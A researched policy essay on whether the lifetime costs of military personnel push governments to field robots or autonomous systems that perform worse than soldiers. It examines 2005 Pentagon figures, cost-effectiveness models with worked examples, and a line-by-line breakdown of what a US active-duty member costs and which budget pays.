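# Lifetime personnel costs as pressure to field autonomous systems that perform worse than people

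## The claim and its terms

Armed forces keep paying for their people long after those people leave, through pensions, healthcare and veterans' benefits. A long-running argument in defence policy holds that these costs push governments to buy machines to do soldiers' work, even machines that do it less well. Most of the public evidence is American. An early statement of the argument, which later writers picked up, appeared in a February 2005 New York Times article on plans by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) for a robot army. *No Robots in TRICARE*, a short notice in Government Executive named after the military's health insurance programme, quoted the key lines. The article put the median lifetime cost of a soldier at about $4 million and growing, "according to a Pentagon study", and suggested that a robot soldier could cost a tenth of that or less. It also reported that the Pentagon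 owed its soldiers $653 billion in future retirement benefits that it could not then pay.

Those lines cover only money. They don't show whether an army would accept a worse machine to get the saving, and the figures also have problems.

### The 2005 figures

The $653 billion figure is the easier one to trace. The Department of Defense's *Military Retirement Fund Fiscal Year 2004 Audited Financial Statements* (2004) lists the fund's unfunded liability on 30 September 2004 as $653.4 billion, which is almost certainly the Times's number. It is the present value of promised pensions, $834.6 billion, less $181.1 billion of assets, and it excludes healthcare and veterans' benefits. It is also an estimate, and the Treasury Department (2026) warns that liabilities of this kind "can vary widely from year to year" as assumptions change. Congress can also change them. The 2004 figure was $93 billion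 higher than the year before, largely because a new law that let some disabled retirees draw both their military pension and their disability compensation added $73.3 billion to what the fund owed.

"Cannot presently pay" is misleading because the money was not yet due. The fund paid out about $37 billion that year and took in about $42 billion, and its managers projected that it would stay solvent for the next twenty years. The Treasury was paying off the shortfall in yearly instalments. The debt arose from service that people had already given, some of it before 1984, so buying a robot in 2005 would not have reduced it. A robot might instead save the future pension of a soldier the army never hires. The services fund such pensions through an accrual charge, a monthly payment into the fund for benefits that current members will draw later. That charge came to $14 billion in 2004.

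The quoted lines don't name the study behind the $4 million figure, and no public document containing the figure has been found. One candidate is "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop", a report by a team at US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas for the services to use together. AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from a military electronics association, describes the report at length and mentions evidence of cost savings, but does not give the $4 million figure. A reference librarian at the U.S. Naval War College searched for the report in 2014, after the command had closed, and could not find it. RAND's *The Cost of a Military Person-Year* (2007) is a less likely match. The Pentagon did sponsor it, but it estimates the cost of a single year of service, and its researchers were still briefing the Army on interim results in June 2005, four months after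 the Times article.

There is some reason to doubt that the Pentagon had a settled figure. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, held more than 100 meetings on the question and reported in *Eliminating Major Gaps in DoD Data on the Fully-Burdened and Life-Cycle Cost* (2013) that the department "does not know, use, or track" what its people cost over their lives. Each service counted different things. The board repeated the finding in *Requiring the Use of Fully Burdened and Life Cycle Personnel Costs* (2019), noting that the department's costing tool still produced a single annual cost. Some office may well have worked out the $4 million figure in the early 2000s, but the department did not routinely use it.

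Without the study, nobody can tell which soldiers the median covered. Under the rules of the time, a regular soldier normally needed twenty years of service to draw a pension, and most recruits leave much sooner, so a median across all recruits would describe someone with no pension. A median across career soldiers would be far higher. By 2008 the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons was giving the $4 million as an average, and a few very expensive cases can pull an average well above the median.

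### What "a tenth" leaves out

The quoted lines also leave open whether the robot's tenth means its purchase price or everything it costs until it is scrapped. Later versions of the argument plainly used the purchase price. The Fiscal Times, in *How a New Army of Robots Can Cut the Defense Budget* (2013), set the $850,000 that a soldier in Afghanistan cost each year against $230,000 for a TALON, a small tracked robot used mainly for bomb disposal. The article called robots cheap to maintain without giving a maintenance figure. (It also priced the Navy's X-47B drone at $813 billion, which must mean million.)

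The largest omission from the comparison is the cost of operators. SWORDS, a TALON robot with a gun mounted on it, cost about $230,000, or some 6 per cent of a soldier's $4 million lifetime cost. But it was remote-controlled, and an army that gives each such robot its own operator still pays a soldier's whole lifetime cost in addition to the price of the robot.

Maintenance adds to the cost of a robot. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of civilian robots, uses an industry estimate that maintaining a standard service robot costs 10–20 per cent of its purchase price each year. Combat is presumably harder on machines. Robots also wear out or get destroyed, so replacing one soldier for a full career may take several of them.

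A rough sum shows how much these items matter. Let H be a soldier's lifetime cost and T the years of service that the robot is to replace. Let R be the robot's price, L the years it lasts and m its yearly upkeep as a share of its price. Let k be the number of operators and mechanics still needed for each soldier replaced, and assume that each of them costs as much as that soldier did. Ignoring interest, the robot saves money only if

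(T / L) × R × (1 + mL) + kH < H

In the Times's figures, H is $4 million and R is $400,000. If a career lasts twenty years, a robot lasts five and annual upkeep is 15 per cent of the purchase price, keeping one robot in service for a whole career costs $2.8 million, seven times its purchase price. That leaves $1.2 million for people, so each operator or mechanic has to cover more than three robots before the army saves anything. If robots last ten years, each person has to cover more than two. If every robot needs a full-time operator, k is 1 and even a free robot saves nothing. The career length and robot lifetimes are illustrative, but k matters whatever their values.

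Development costs are harder to determine. Heather Roff-Perkins, then a visiting professor at the University of Denver, pointed out in 2014 that companies, universities and government laboratories share the research, and that many of them may not publish what they spend. Spending also continues after delivery. The US Navy began work on Aegis, its shipboard weapons system, in 1968 and was still paying to develop it more than forty years later. She concluded that the cost of autonomous weapons would be astronomical. Her examples don't fully support that conclusion, because a large development bill spread over thousands of machines may add little to the cost of each.

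The soldier's cost can also be overstated. The Reserve Forces Policy Board wanted the cost of a service member to include a share of weapons purchases, construction and research. That may suit the Board's purpose of comparing reservists with full-time troops. In a comparison with robots, however, it would add to the soldier's cost equipment and buildings that a robot force might need too.

### Costs and machines

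A fair comparison of people and equipment needs a whole-life cost for each. Lifetime personnel cost is everything a government pays because it employed one service member, from recruitment to the last pension or medical payment. It includes deferred compensation, which is pay earned during service but received afterward, chiefly as pensions, retiree healthcare and veterans' benefits. Life-cycle cost is the equivalent for equipment and covers development, purchase, operating and support, and disposal. Operating and support cost is the recurring part and includes the crew, so adding a tank crew's lifetime cost to the tank's life-cycle cost counts some of the same pay twice.

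"Robot" is a loose term. The U.S. Army's *Robotics Strategy White Paper* (2009) defined a robot as a device capable of "sensing, comprehending, and interacting with its environment", but noted that human operators were remotely controlling all of the Army's ground and air robots. An autonomous system, as the term is used here, carries out all or much of a task without a person controlling each step. A remotely piloted aircraft has no one aboard, but a crew on the ground flies it. Crew-reducing automation is equipment meant to let a ship, vehicle or weapon run with fewer people, as on a warship designed for a smaller crew.

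Much of the historical evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft and crew-reducing automation, because armed forces have used them long enough to produce budgets, accident records and test results. This evidence bears directly on how buyers behave, including whether a service that wanted to save on personnel acted on that aim, whether it achieved the savings, and what it did when the equipment fell short. It is a much weaker guide to how well an autonomous system performs. A drone crash caused by a failed radio link reveals little about a machine that needs no link, and nothing about how often software would pick the wrong target. Evidence from remotely piloted aircraft may also understate the financial appeal of autonomy, because these aircraft still need crews, which keeps k high.

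### What counts as worse

"Worse than people" can mean at least four things: the machine completes fewer of its tasks, breaks down more often, is more dangerous to its own side, or is more dangerous to others, especially civilians. The same machine can be worse than people on one measure and better on another.

One example is SWORDS, an armed ground robot. Strange Horizons reported that in tests it repeatedly hit targets up to two kilometres away, which few soldiers could match, but that movement reduced its accuracy. Early versions sometimes ignored commands or obeyed them up to eight seconds late. The operator was safer because they could stay out of the line of fire, but troops near the robot may not have been. Kevin Fahey, an Army official, said a gun had started moving when no one intended it to. The manufacturer denied that this had ever happened in the field and admitted only to three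 minor faults in earlier testing, which it said had been fixed. On the danger to others, an engineering professor at West Point, the Army's academy, thought the difficulty of identifying a target well enough to justify lethal force was one of the things holding armed ground robots back.

A shortfall here means that a system has measured worse than the people it replaces, or worse than the buyer's own requirement, in performance, reliability or safety. A system can fall short of one standard and not the other. For example, a drone may miss an ambitious reliability target and still do the job better than the crew before it, or it may meet a modest target that any competent crew would beat.

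### Three links

The argument depends on three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

One part of the claim is that the pressure exists, meaning that lifetime personnel costs are large enough, and fall on defence budgets directly enough, to squeeze other spending. A large cost does not necessarily create this pressure. The $653 billion, for example, is a debt for past service that the Treasury is paying off, so it puts little pressure on a general choosing between a soldier and a machine.

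Another claim, open to more serious doubts, is that the pressure drives decisions. Planners cannot respond to a cost they do not see. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst quoted in CSBA's *Budget Studies Could Change Mix of Active, Reserve Forces*, said the services were not counting their people's healthcare and retirement costs in full "because they don't have an incentive to do that". Planners who do see the cost can cut it without fielding autonomous systems, such as by trimming benefits or shrinking the force. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, which thought the trend in personnel costs unsustainable, drew attention to reservists, who by its count cost less than a third as much as full-time troops when not called up.

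Motives are also hard to establish. Popular Science's *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General* covers an Army general's suggestion that robots might replace a quarter of combat soldiers by 2030. The reporter, not the general, named the cost of people as a major reason, acknowledging that it was "not explicitly stated". Roff-Perkins thought the main reason for building such weapons was to gain an advantage without risking one's own troops. Good evidence for a link between personnel costs and fielding decisions would be a decision that changed because someone raised a personnel saving.

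The remaining claim is that the decisions accept machines that perform worse than people. Officials have at times ruled this out. Gordon Johnson, who led the "Unmanned Effects" team, told AFCEA that autonomous machines belonged on the battlefield only if they were at least as good as humans and saved lives, and that the military would have to think again if they didn't save money. The U.S. Army expected people to keep control of its robots until the technology for complex tasks was proven. Such statements are weak evidence of what the military will do. But the Army did send three SWORDS robots to Iraq, each costing well under a tenth of $4 million, and never let them fire a shot. It gave no official reason, so the case is suggestive at most, but the low price was evidently not enough to get the robots used in combat.

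A buyer may field a machine that is clearly worse than people for reasons other than personnel costs. Roff-Perkins quotes a 1985 warning by Dreyfus and Dreyfus that once governments have spent vast sums on artificial intelligence, they will be tempted to install questionable systems to justify the expense. A machine fielded for that reason could be worse than people on all four measures without being evidence that pensions influenced the decision. Personnel costs explain the decision only if the buyer knew about the shortfall and took the machine anyway to save on those costs.

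## Economic theory: when a buyer chooses a cheaper but worse machine

Buying a worse machine can make sense when the savings pay for enough extra machines to finish more work than a human crew would. Defence analysts have compared weapons on this basis for decades. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, defined cost-effectiveness as combat effectiveness per dollar spent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963). *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to artificial intelligence. It divides a language model's cost per attempt by its chance of success, and compares the result with the cost of hiring a human expert.

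### The cost of a completed task

Let C be what a unit costs in a year and q the number of tasks it completes, with h standing for the crewed unit and m for the machine. A buyer who wants to pay as little as possible for each completed task picks the machine when

C_m / q_m < C_h / q_h

Suppose, for illustration, that a crewed unit costs $10 million a year and completes 95 of the 100 tasks it attempts, while a machine costs $6 million and completes 70. Each completed task costs about $105,000 with the crew and $86,000 with the machine. The buyer picks the machine, although it fails six times as often. The two would cost the same per completed task if the machine completed only 57 tasks.

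Personnel costs affect the buyer's choice through that tie point, which equals C_m × q_h / C_h. If the crew's cost rises to $12 million and the machine's stays at $6 million, the tie point drops from 57 tasks to between 47 and 48. The buyer will therefore accept a worse machine as people become more expensive. But machines need operators and mechanics too, and if higher pay raised both costs by the same percentage, the tie point wouldn't change.

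The rule also assumes there is always more work to do. *Some Problems in Cost Analysis* (Abert, 1965), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, described two sound ways to compare weapons: give each side the same budget, or require the same effectiveness from each. In the example, $30 million buys either three crews that complete 285 tasks or five machines that complete 350. Completing 95 tasks takes $10 million of crew or about $8.1 million of machines. Both comparisons favour the machine, but only if there are enough tasks for the extra machines to attempt. If only 100 tasks come up each year, and none can be retried, the choice is between 95 completed tasks for $10 million and 70 for $6 million. The crew's 25 extra tasks then cost $160,000 each. A buyer who values a completed task at more than that should keep the crew, even though its average cost per task is higher.

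Abert distrusted ratios such as cost per kill because they depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about the war. Assuming twice as many sorties per aircraft halves the cost per sortie. Abert gave the example of a study that makes a missile look cheapest by spreading the cost of its launchers over 300,000 firings, when the proposal is to buy 7,000 missiles. The choice of targets can also determine the result. A machine that completes 70 tasks in 100 may manage nearly all the easy ones and hardly any of the hard ones, so an analyst who lists mostly easy tasks will find that the machine matches the crew.

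Another difficulty is that weapons depend on one another. *Inadequacy of Cost Per "Kill" as Measure of Effectiveness* accepts the measure in many cases where the parts of a defence system work separately, but finds it often misleading when they interact. *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects* (Schuh, 2026) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, where ordinary fighters looked much cheaper than the F-117 stealth aircraft but needed escorts and jammers to survive. One group of 41 aircraft went after a single target (the article's main text says eight), while 20 F-117s went after 28. A cheap drone that needs similar protection has a much higher C_m than its price suggests.

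It's also unclear how often anyone applies the rule. Schuh, a US Air Force major, writes that the Pentagon has no consistent framework for comparing forces by what they achieve for the money. RAND's *An Enterprise Cost-Effectiveness Approach to Decisionmaking* lists obstacles including defining the effect, allowing for the enemy's responses and dealing with parts of a large organisation that pursue their own interests.

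### Who pays for the failures

In the example so far, a failure wastes the attempt and does no other harm. Real failures can be much more expensive. A failed supply run may leave troops without ammunition, and a strike on the wrong building may kill the people inside. Let N be the number of tasks attempted and L the loss that the buyer bears for each failure. The cost of a completed task becomes

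(C + (N − q) × L) / q

Now suppose that each failure does $200,000 of damage. The buyer's choice depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for.

| Share of the damage the buyer pays | Crew, per completed task | Machine, per completed task | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $105,300 | $85,700 | Machine |
| A quarter | $107,900 | $107,100 | Machine, narrowly |
| All | $115,800 | $171,400 | Crew |

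The buyer stops preferring the machine when its share of each loss reaches $52,000, or 26 per cent. If a buyer pays for all the damage and still prefers a worse machine, as it would if each failure did only $30,000 of damage, then accepting lower quality is efficient. The worrying case is a buyer who pays only a quarter of the damage. Choosing the machine saves that buyer about $750 on each completed task but raises the total cost, including the damage that falls on others, by about $55,600.

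The others may be civilians, allied troops or another branch of the same armed forces. Quade (1965), in the RAND paper *Cost-Effectiveness*, argued that analysts comparing ways to eliminate guerrillas must count damage to civilians as a cost, because it "may recruit more guerrillas". That reason applies only when harm to others also raises the buyer's own costs. If the victims can neither retaliate nor claim compensation, a buyer minimising its own costs has no reason to count the harm to them.

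The loss from a failure may also differ between the crew and the machine, because a failed crewed task can kill the crew. Even if the buyer pays the full $200,000 for each machine failure, it would prefer the machine if a failed crewed task cost it more than about $1.26 million on average. Voters who would rather lose equipment than soldiers raise the cost of a crewed failure. A government that picks the machine for this reason is paying to keep its troops safe, and it might do the same if soldiers had no pensions.

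### When the buyer sees only part of the cost

The service that employs the crew may not pay all of the crew's deferred benefits. Suppose another department pays $2 million of the crew's $10 million cost. The crew then costs the service $84,200 per completed task, slightly less than the machine's $85,700, so the service keeps the crew even though the machine would cost the government less. In this example, the decision changes if the other department pays more than about $1.86 million. A service that doesn't bear the full cost of its personnel is therefore more likely to choose people over machines.

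How analysts count costs can have a similar effect. Schuh recommends leaving out indirect costs, such as a share of a training base, because they are hard to assign and rarely change the result. That may be true when comparing two crewed aircraft, but training could be one of the largest differences between a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft. Leaving it out would then make the crew look cheaper than it is.

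Abert's method may favour machines instead. It excludes the cost of replacing equipment lost in a war, on the grounds that nobody can predict how long the war will last or what prices will be. This makes the option that would lose more equipment look cheaper than it is, and for an attritable drone those losses could be much of the real cost. If a major war seemed likely, Abert thought planners should economise on whatever would run short, such as trained manpower. A country expecting such a war might therefore choose machines even if they saved no money.

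Hidden costs can also cancel out, so better accounting for pensions can make decisions worse if the accounting for failures doesn't improve too. The buyer who pays a quarter of the damage from failures narrowly prefers the machine. If another department takes over just $72,000 of the crew's yearly cost, this buyer goes back to the crew, which is the better choice once all the damage is counted. If a reform then makes the buyer pay the full cost of the crew but still only a quarter of the damage, the buyer switches to the machine and the total cost rises.

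A buyer may also pay its people more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call the excess a rent. A firm compares the machine's cost with the wage it has to pay, but the economy gives up only what those workers would otherwise produce. If the machine's cost falls between the two, the firm automates and the economy loses. Suppose $2 million of the crew's $10 million is rent. The crew then costs the economy $84,200 per completed task, less than the machine does, but it costs the buyer $105,300, so the buyer picks the machine.

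For the US economy between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this kind of inefficiency offset 60–90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. Their estimate may not apply to armed forces, because their definition of rent excludes extra pay for hazards and specialised skills. Any part of a pension beyond what a service needs to recruit and keep someone is a rent, but if that person would not accept the danger without the pension, replacing them with a machine saves a real cost.

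### Minimum requirements and waivers

Armed forces usually set a minimum standard as well as considering cost. Quade described the narrow form of cost-effectiveness analysis as finding the cheapest way to meet a mission requirement, or getting the most from a fixed budget. If the requirement is to complete 90 of every 100 tasks attempted, the machine in the example does not qualify, whatever its price, and the buyer has to pay for the crew. If the buyer waives the requirement, the machine is again the cheapest option.

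Whether machines can meet the requirement depends on its wording. If the whole force must complete 95 tasks a year, with no limit on attempts, machines can do it for about $8.1 million, but they will fail about 41 times, compared with 5 times for the crew. Requiring a high enough success rate for each attempt would rule out the machines.

A minimum completion rate can protect people who would otherwise bear the cost of failures. If each failure does $200,000 of damage, a $6 million machine must complete at least 83 tasks in 100 for its total cost per completed task to be as low as the crew's. With the minimum set at 83, even a buyer who pays nothing for failures will choose the option with the lower total cost. Allowing a machine that completes only 70 saves the buyer about $1.9 million for every 95 tasks completed but costs others about $7.1 million.

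But a fixed minimum can exclude a machine worth buying. A machine costing $3 million would need to complete only 73 tasks to match the crew, so a minimum of 83 would wrongly exclude one that completed 75. A waiver therefore does not by itself show that a buyer has made a bad trade, because the requirement may have been stricter than the job needed.

Waivers also become easier to justify as a project goes on. Both Abert and Schuh leave out sunk costs, which are money already spent that the buyer can't recover. Suppose that $2 million of the machine's yearly cost is its share of development. Once the buyer has spent that money, only $4 million a year is still avoidable, and the tie point falls from 57 tasks to 38. A machine that nobody would have approved at the start can therefore be the cheapest option even after it has failed its tests. Choosing it on these grounds differs from fielding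 a machine to justify what it cost, because the buyer is right to ignore past spending.

Some theories predict that armed forces will instead buy too much quality. Rogerson (1990), in *Quality vs. Quantity in Military Procurement*, examined the common complaint that the same money would produce a stronger defence if spent on a larger number of simpler weapons. Rogerson showed that the way procurement decisions are organised can cause this bias towards quality, even if officers get no private satisfaction from advanced technology. *Is there a bias toward excessive quality in defense procurement?* (2001) offers another model, in which the bias results from when buyers make decisions and what information they have at the time. If these models are right, pressure to accept cheaper and less capable equipment could correct an existing bias. However, the models concern the choice between a few good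 weapons and many simpler ones, and an overly sophisticated weapon can also replace people.

A buyer can also get worse performance without agreeing to it. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* examines a rule requiring US agencies to advertise certain defence contracts. Advertising brought in more bidders and lowered prices, but cost overruns and delays got worse. Something similar could happen with a machine whose weaknesses appear only after delivery.

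### Many poor machines for a few good crews

The cost-per-task rule works best when a buyer can try again after a failure. Erol and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If so, a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time will complete 97.3 per cent of tasks within three attempts, compared with 95 per cent for the crew on a single attempt. Since most tasks need only one attempt, the average cost is about $83,400 per task. Photographing a bridge could be such a task, as long as the buyer can tell when a drone has failed and has time to send another.

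If there is no time to send the machines one after another, the buyer has to send all three at once. That costs $180,000, compared with $100,000 for one attempt by the crew. For three machines to cost no more than the crew, each could cost at most about $3.3 million a year, a third of the crew's cost. Cheap machines can therefore replace good crews on urgent tasks, but only if they are much cheaper than the simple rule implies.

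More machines help much less if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose that jamming or a software fault defeats every machine on 20 of the 100 tasks, and that each machine completes 87.5 per cent of the rest. One machine still completes 70 tasks, as before. But three machines on every task can complete at most 80, and adding more would not raise that limit. Measuring how often a single machine succeeds would not reveal the problem.

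Research on language models gives some reason to expect shared failures in software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models that are individually accurate or that share a developer or basic design. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. These are tests of text models answering questions, so the numbers don't transfer to drones. But a fleet of drones may well run copies of one program, so there is little reason to assume that their errors would be less alike than those of models from three different companies.

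Whether extra attempts help also depends on whether anyone can tell which ones succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A buyer who can check the results might get close to 98.4 per cent. An army can often check whether a bridge is still standing and send another drone if it is. It can't decide whether a person is a combatant this way, because the person may be dead by the time it finds out.

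Long tasks are harder for unreliable machines to complete, even when the failures are independent. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one failed step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's summary of the model, in which he adds that making any one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. Suppose a mission has ten steps, and the crew gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time and the machine 96.5 per cent. The crew completes about 95 missions in 100 and the machine about 70, the same figures as in the main example. If the mission has twenty steps, the crew completes about 90 and the machine only 49. At the same yearly costs, a completed twenty-step mission costs about $111,000 with the crew and $122,000 with the machine, so the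 crew is cheaper even if failures do no further damage.

Giving each step to whoever does it best can be a mistake. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that when the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, automating one changes the return to automating the rest, and a buyer may have to automate several at once. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a related result for work done as a sequence of steps. A firm that wants to minimise costs may give AI a step that people do better, because the step belongs to a chain that AI can carry out without a break.

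The same reasoning could apply to an aircraft. If a pilot is much better than software at one part of a flight but has to stay aboard for all of it, automating the other parts saves little on personnel. Removing the pilot saves much more but worsens performance on that one part. A buyer could knowingly accept this, and the choice would be efficient if the total saving exceeded the total cost of the extra failures.

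### So-so technologies

A machine can also do the job as well as people and still bring little benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for firms to replace workers with them but barely raise productivity. Automation reduces demand for labour by taking tasks away from workers, but it also lowers costs, and the savings can create demand for workers elsewhere. With a so-so technology, the savings are too small to make up for the lost tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that these technologies threaten jobs and wages more than those that raise productivity a lot.

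Suppose a machine costs $9.9 million a year and completes 95 tasks, as many as the crew. The buyer replaces the whole crew to save 1 per cent. This machine is so-so, but it isn't worse than people at the job. Personnel costs could drive an army to buy thousands of machines like it without any loss of performance, although the savings would free little money for anything else.

The 70-task machine does the job worse than the crew but cuts the buyer's cost per completed task by 19 per cent. If each failure does $200,000 of damage to other people, the full cost per completed task is 48 per cent higher than the crew's. Unlike a so-so technology, which raises productivity slightly, the machine then causes a loss that appears as a gain in the buyer's accounts.

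## What a service member costs over a lifetime, and who pays

Four budgets cover the lifetime cost of a US service member: those of the member's own service, the wider Defense Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Treasury. The service that chooses between people and machines pays from only one of them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, put military compensation in the 2025 budget request at $600 billion, including veterans' benefits. After adjusting for inflation, that was 162 per cent more than in 1980 and 151 per cent more than in 1999, according to CBO's *Defense and National Security*. Those percentages imply that the total, in 2025 prices, rose only from about $229 billion in 1980 to $239 billion in 1999, so nearly all the growth came after 1999.

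### Pay, allowances and bonuses

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) requested $205.1 billion for military personnel. The total, listed in *Military Personnel Programs (M-1)* (2026), includes reservists and the National Guard. The active forces account for about $173 billion, before small reimbursements from other agencies, or about $133,000 for each of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty.

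Basic pay makes up almost half of this, at $82.4 billion. Housing allowances cost another $30.0 billion, and food $8.4 billion. The services pay for these from their own personnel accounts, so a service saves the money immediately when it employs one fewer person. These are the costs of a soldier most likely to affect a decision about machines.

This cost is also partly a political choice. Basic pay normally rises each January in line with civilian wages, which would have meant a 3.6 per cent raise in 2027. The President proposed 7 per cent for junior ranks, 6 per cent for the middle ranks and 5 per cent for senior officers, at a cost of $5.8 billion. *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a note by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), points out that an official review in 2025 found military pay "more than adequate" by civilian standards and expressed doubt that general raises were worth their cost.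 The House Armed Services Committee still backed the larger raise, while the Senate Armed Services Committee kept to 3.6 per cent. The support for a larger raise suggests that the government was not desperate to hold down personnel costs.

The request does not list retention bonuses separately. It includes them in "special pays", which also cover such things as duty at sea and total $5.3 billion for the active forces. That total is only 3 per cent of active personnel costs and less than the proposed raise would cost. Special pay equals about 11 per cent of basic pay in the Navy and 5 per cent in the Army, and bonuses for a scarce skill can be much larger. The 2025 review listed targeted enlistment bonuses among the tools that could solve some staffing problems more efficiently than a general raise.

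### How the pension charge works

Actuaries set the accrual charge for pensions as a percentage of basic pay. In simplified form, they take a group of new recruits and calculate

charge rate = present value of the group's future pensions / present value of the group's future basic pay

Present value is the amount that, with interest, would cover the later payments. If the actuaries' assumptions are right, charging this rate throughout the group's careers pays for all its pensions.

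Suppose 100 recruits each earn $60,000 a year in basic pay. Eighty leave after five years with no pension. The other 20 serve for twenty years and retire on pensions worth $600,000 each. Ignoring interest, the group earns $48 million in pay and $12 million in pensions, so the pension contribution rate is 25 per cent of basic pay, and the service pays $15,000 a year for every member.

Replacing one of the five-year recruits with a machine saves the service $75,000 in pension charges, although that recruit would never have drawn a pension. Replacing a career member saves the service $300,000 in charges, but the government avoids a pension worth $600,000. The charge therefore overstates the pension saving from automating jobs that people do briefly and understates it for jobs they do for a whole career. The real charge has the same weakness. In the 2027 request it is about 20 per cent of basic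 pay for both officers and enlisted people, although officers are more likely to stay long enough to draw a pension.

A reform that took effect in 2018 cut the pension but let members who leave before earning one take some retirement money with them. Under the old plan, a retiree received 2.5 per cent of basic pay, averaged over the three best-paid years, for each year served, or 50 per cent after twenty years. The new plan pays 2 per cent a year, or 40 per cent after twenty years. The government also contributes up to 5 per cent of basic pay to a personal savings account, most of it by matching what the member saves, and pays a mid-career bonus, called continuation pay, to those who agree to stay. People already in the forces could keep the old plan. Because recruits who leave early can now cost the government more, replacing them with autonomous systems saves a little more than it used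 to.

The charge for the active forces fell from $19.0 billion in 2025 to $16.6 billion in the 2027 request, although their basic pay rose by 14 per cent. As a share of basic pay, it fell from 26 per cent to 20 per cent. The reform probably explains part of the fall, as recruits with smaller pensions replace people on the old plan, but changes in the actuaries' assumptions can also move the rate. Savings contributions rose by much less than the charge fell, from $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion.

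The Treasury's share, by contrast, has risen. It pays the extra cost of letting some disabled retirees draw both a military pension and disability compensation. The White House's *Other Defense—Civil Programs* (2026) labels these payments accruals, which suggests that they cover benefits building up now, and shows them rising from $22.6 billion in 2025 to $31.6 billion in 2027. Over the same period, the services' payments, including those for reservists and the Coast Guard, fell from $23.2 billion to $19.6 billion. The combined charge rose by 12 per cent, while the services' share dropped from about half to 38 per cent.

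### Healthcare

The Defense Health Program, a department-wide budget, pays for most healthcare for serving members, retirees and their families. In *FY2026 Budget Request for the Military Health System* (2025), CRS reports a request of $40.5 billion for the programme. The total military health request was $64.0 billion, which also included the pay of uniformed medical staff and an accrual charge for retirees' care.

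The system covers 9.4 million people, about seven for every person on active duty, so dividing its budget by the number of troops would greatly overstate what each one costs. The Reserve Forces Policy Board divided the programme's cost between active and reserve members and estimated it at about $20,300 per active member in 2018. That figure is only a rough guide to how much employing one person fewer would save, because military hospitals have fixed costs and many of their patients have already retired.

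A separate fund pays for retirees who qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The services' contributions depend on how many people they expect to employ, so, unlike the pension charge, they don't rise with pay. They come to nearly $8,800 per active member in the 2027 request. For the active forces, these contributions have risen by $2.7 billion since 2025, more than the pension charge has fallen.

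Retirees under 65 have no such fund. Someone who enlists at 18 can retire at 38, and the Defense Health Program may then cover that person for 27 years. This care takes money from the current defence budget, but automating jobs now cannot remove the cost, because these retirees have already earned the benefit.

The Pentagon has treated the financial pressure as a problem within healthcare. Military Times (2026) reported a proposal to split the health programme into two accounts for 2027, one for military hospitals and care for active-duty personnel and the other for Tricare and other private care. The aim was to stop the costs of one from affecting the other. The proposal is good evidence of financial pressure, but the money at risk was for medical care, and the remedy was a change in accounting.

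### Veterans' benefits

The largest deferred cost is disability compensation and medical care for veterans, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides outside the defence budget. People can qualify without serving long enough for a pension. Congress funds most of this as the costs come due, with no charge to the service that employed the veteran.

In the CBO working paper *Accrual Accounting for Veterans' Benefits*, Woodward (2026) estimated that if the government funded future disability and health benefits in advance, the charge would be about $90,000 a year for each active-duty member. That is more than average basic pay (about $63,000) and seven times the pension charge.

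The estimate assumes that current policies continue, and those policies have become more expensive. According to CBO's *Atlas of Military Compensation* (2023), VA's funding has grown since 2000 even though the number of veterans has fallen. In the 2024 request, its budgets for income support and medical care were each approaching the size of the military personnel budget. Veterans who served after the 11 September 2001 attacks claim benefits more often, and for a longer list of conditions. *Average VA disability payments rose nearly 40% in past 14 years* (Kime, 2026) reports on a study that acknowledged high deployment rates in those years.

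An average of $90,000 doesn't measure how much automating a particular job would save. A machine that takes over bomb disposal would presumably prevent more injuries than one that takes over filing, but analysts who used the average would estimate the same saving for both.

### Adding up one year

The table combines these items. The service's costs come from the 2027 request, assuming 1.3 million active members. The healthcare figure is for 2018, so it is probably too low. The Treasury figure is an upper limit because some of that money is for reservists.

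| Cost of one active-duty member | Budget that pays | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | Service | $63,400 |
| Housing and food | Service | $29,500 |
| Bonuses and other special or incentive pay | Service | $4,900 |
| Moves, payroll tax and other personnel costs | Service | $12,700 |
| Pension charge and savings contributions | Service | $14,100 |
| Charge for retirees' healthcare | Service | $8,800 |
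| Current healthcare | Defense Health Program | $20,300 |
| Extra pension for disabled retirees | Treasury | Up to $24,300 |
| Future veterans' benefits | VA | $90,000 |

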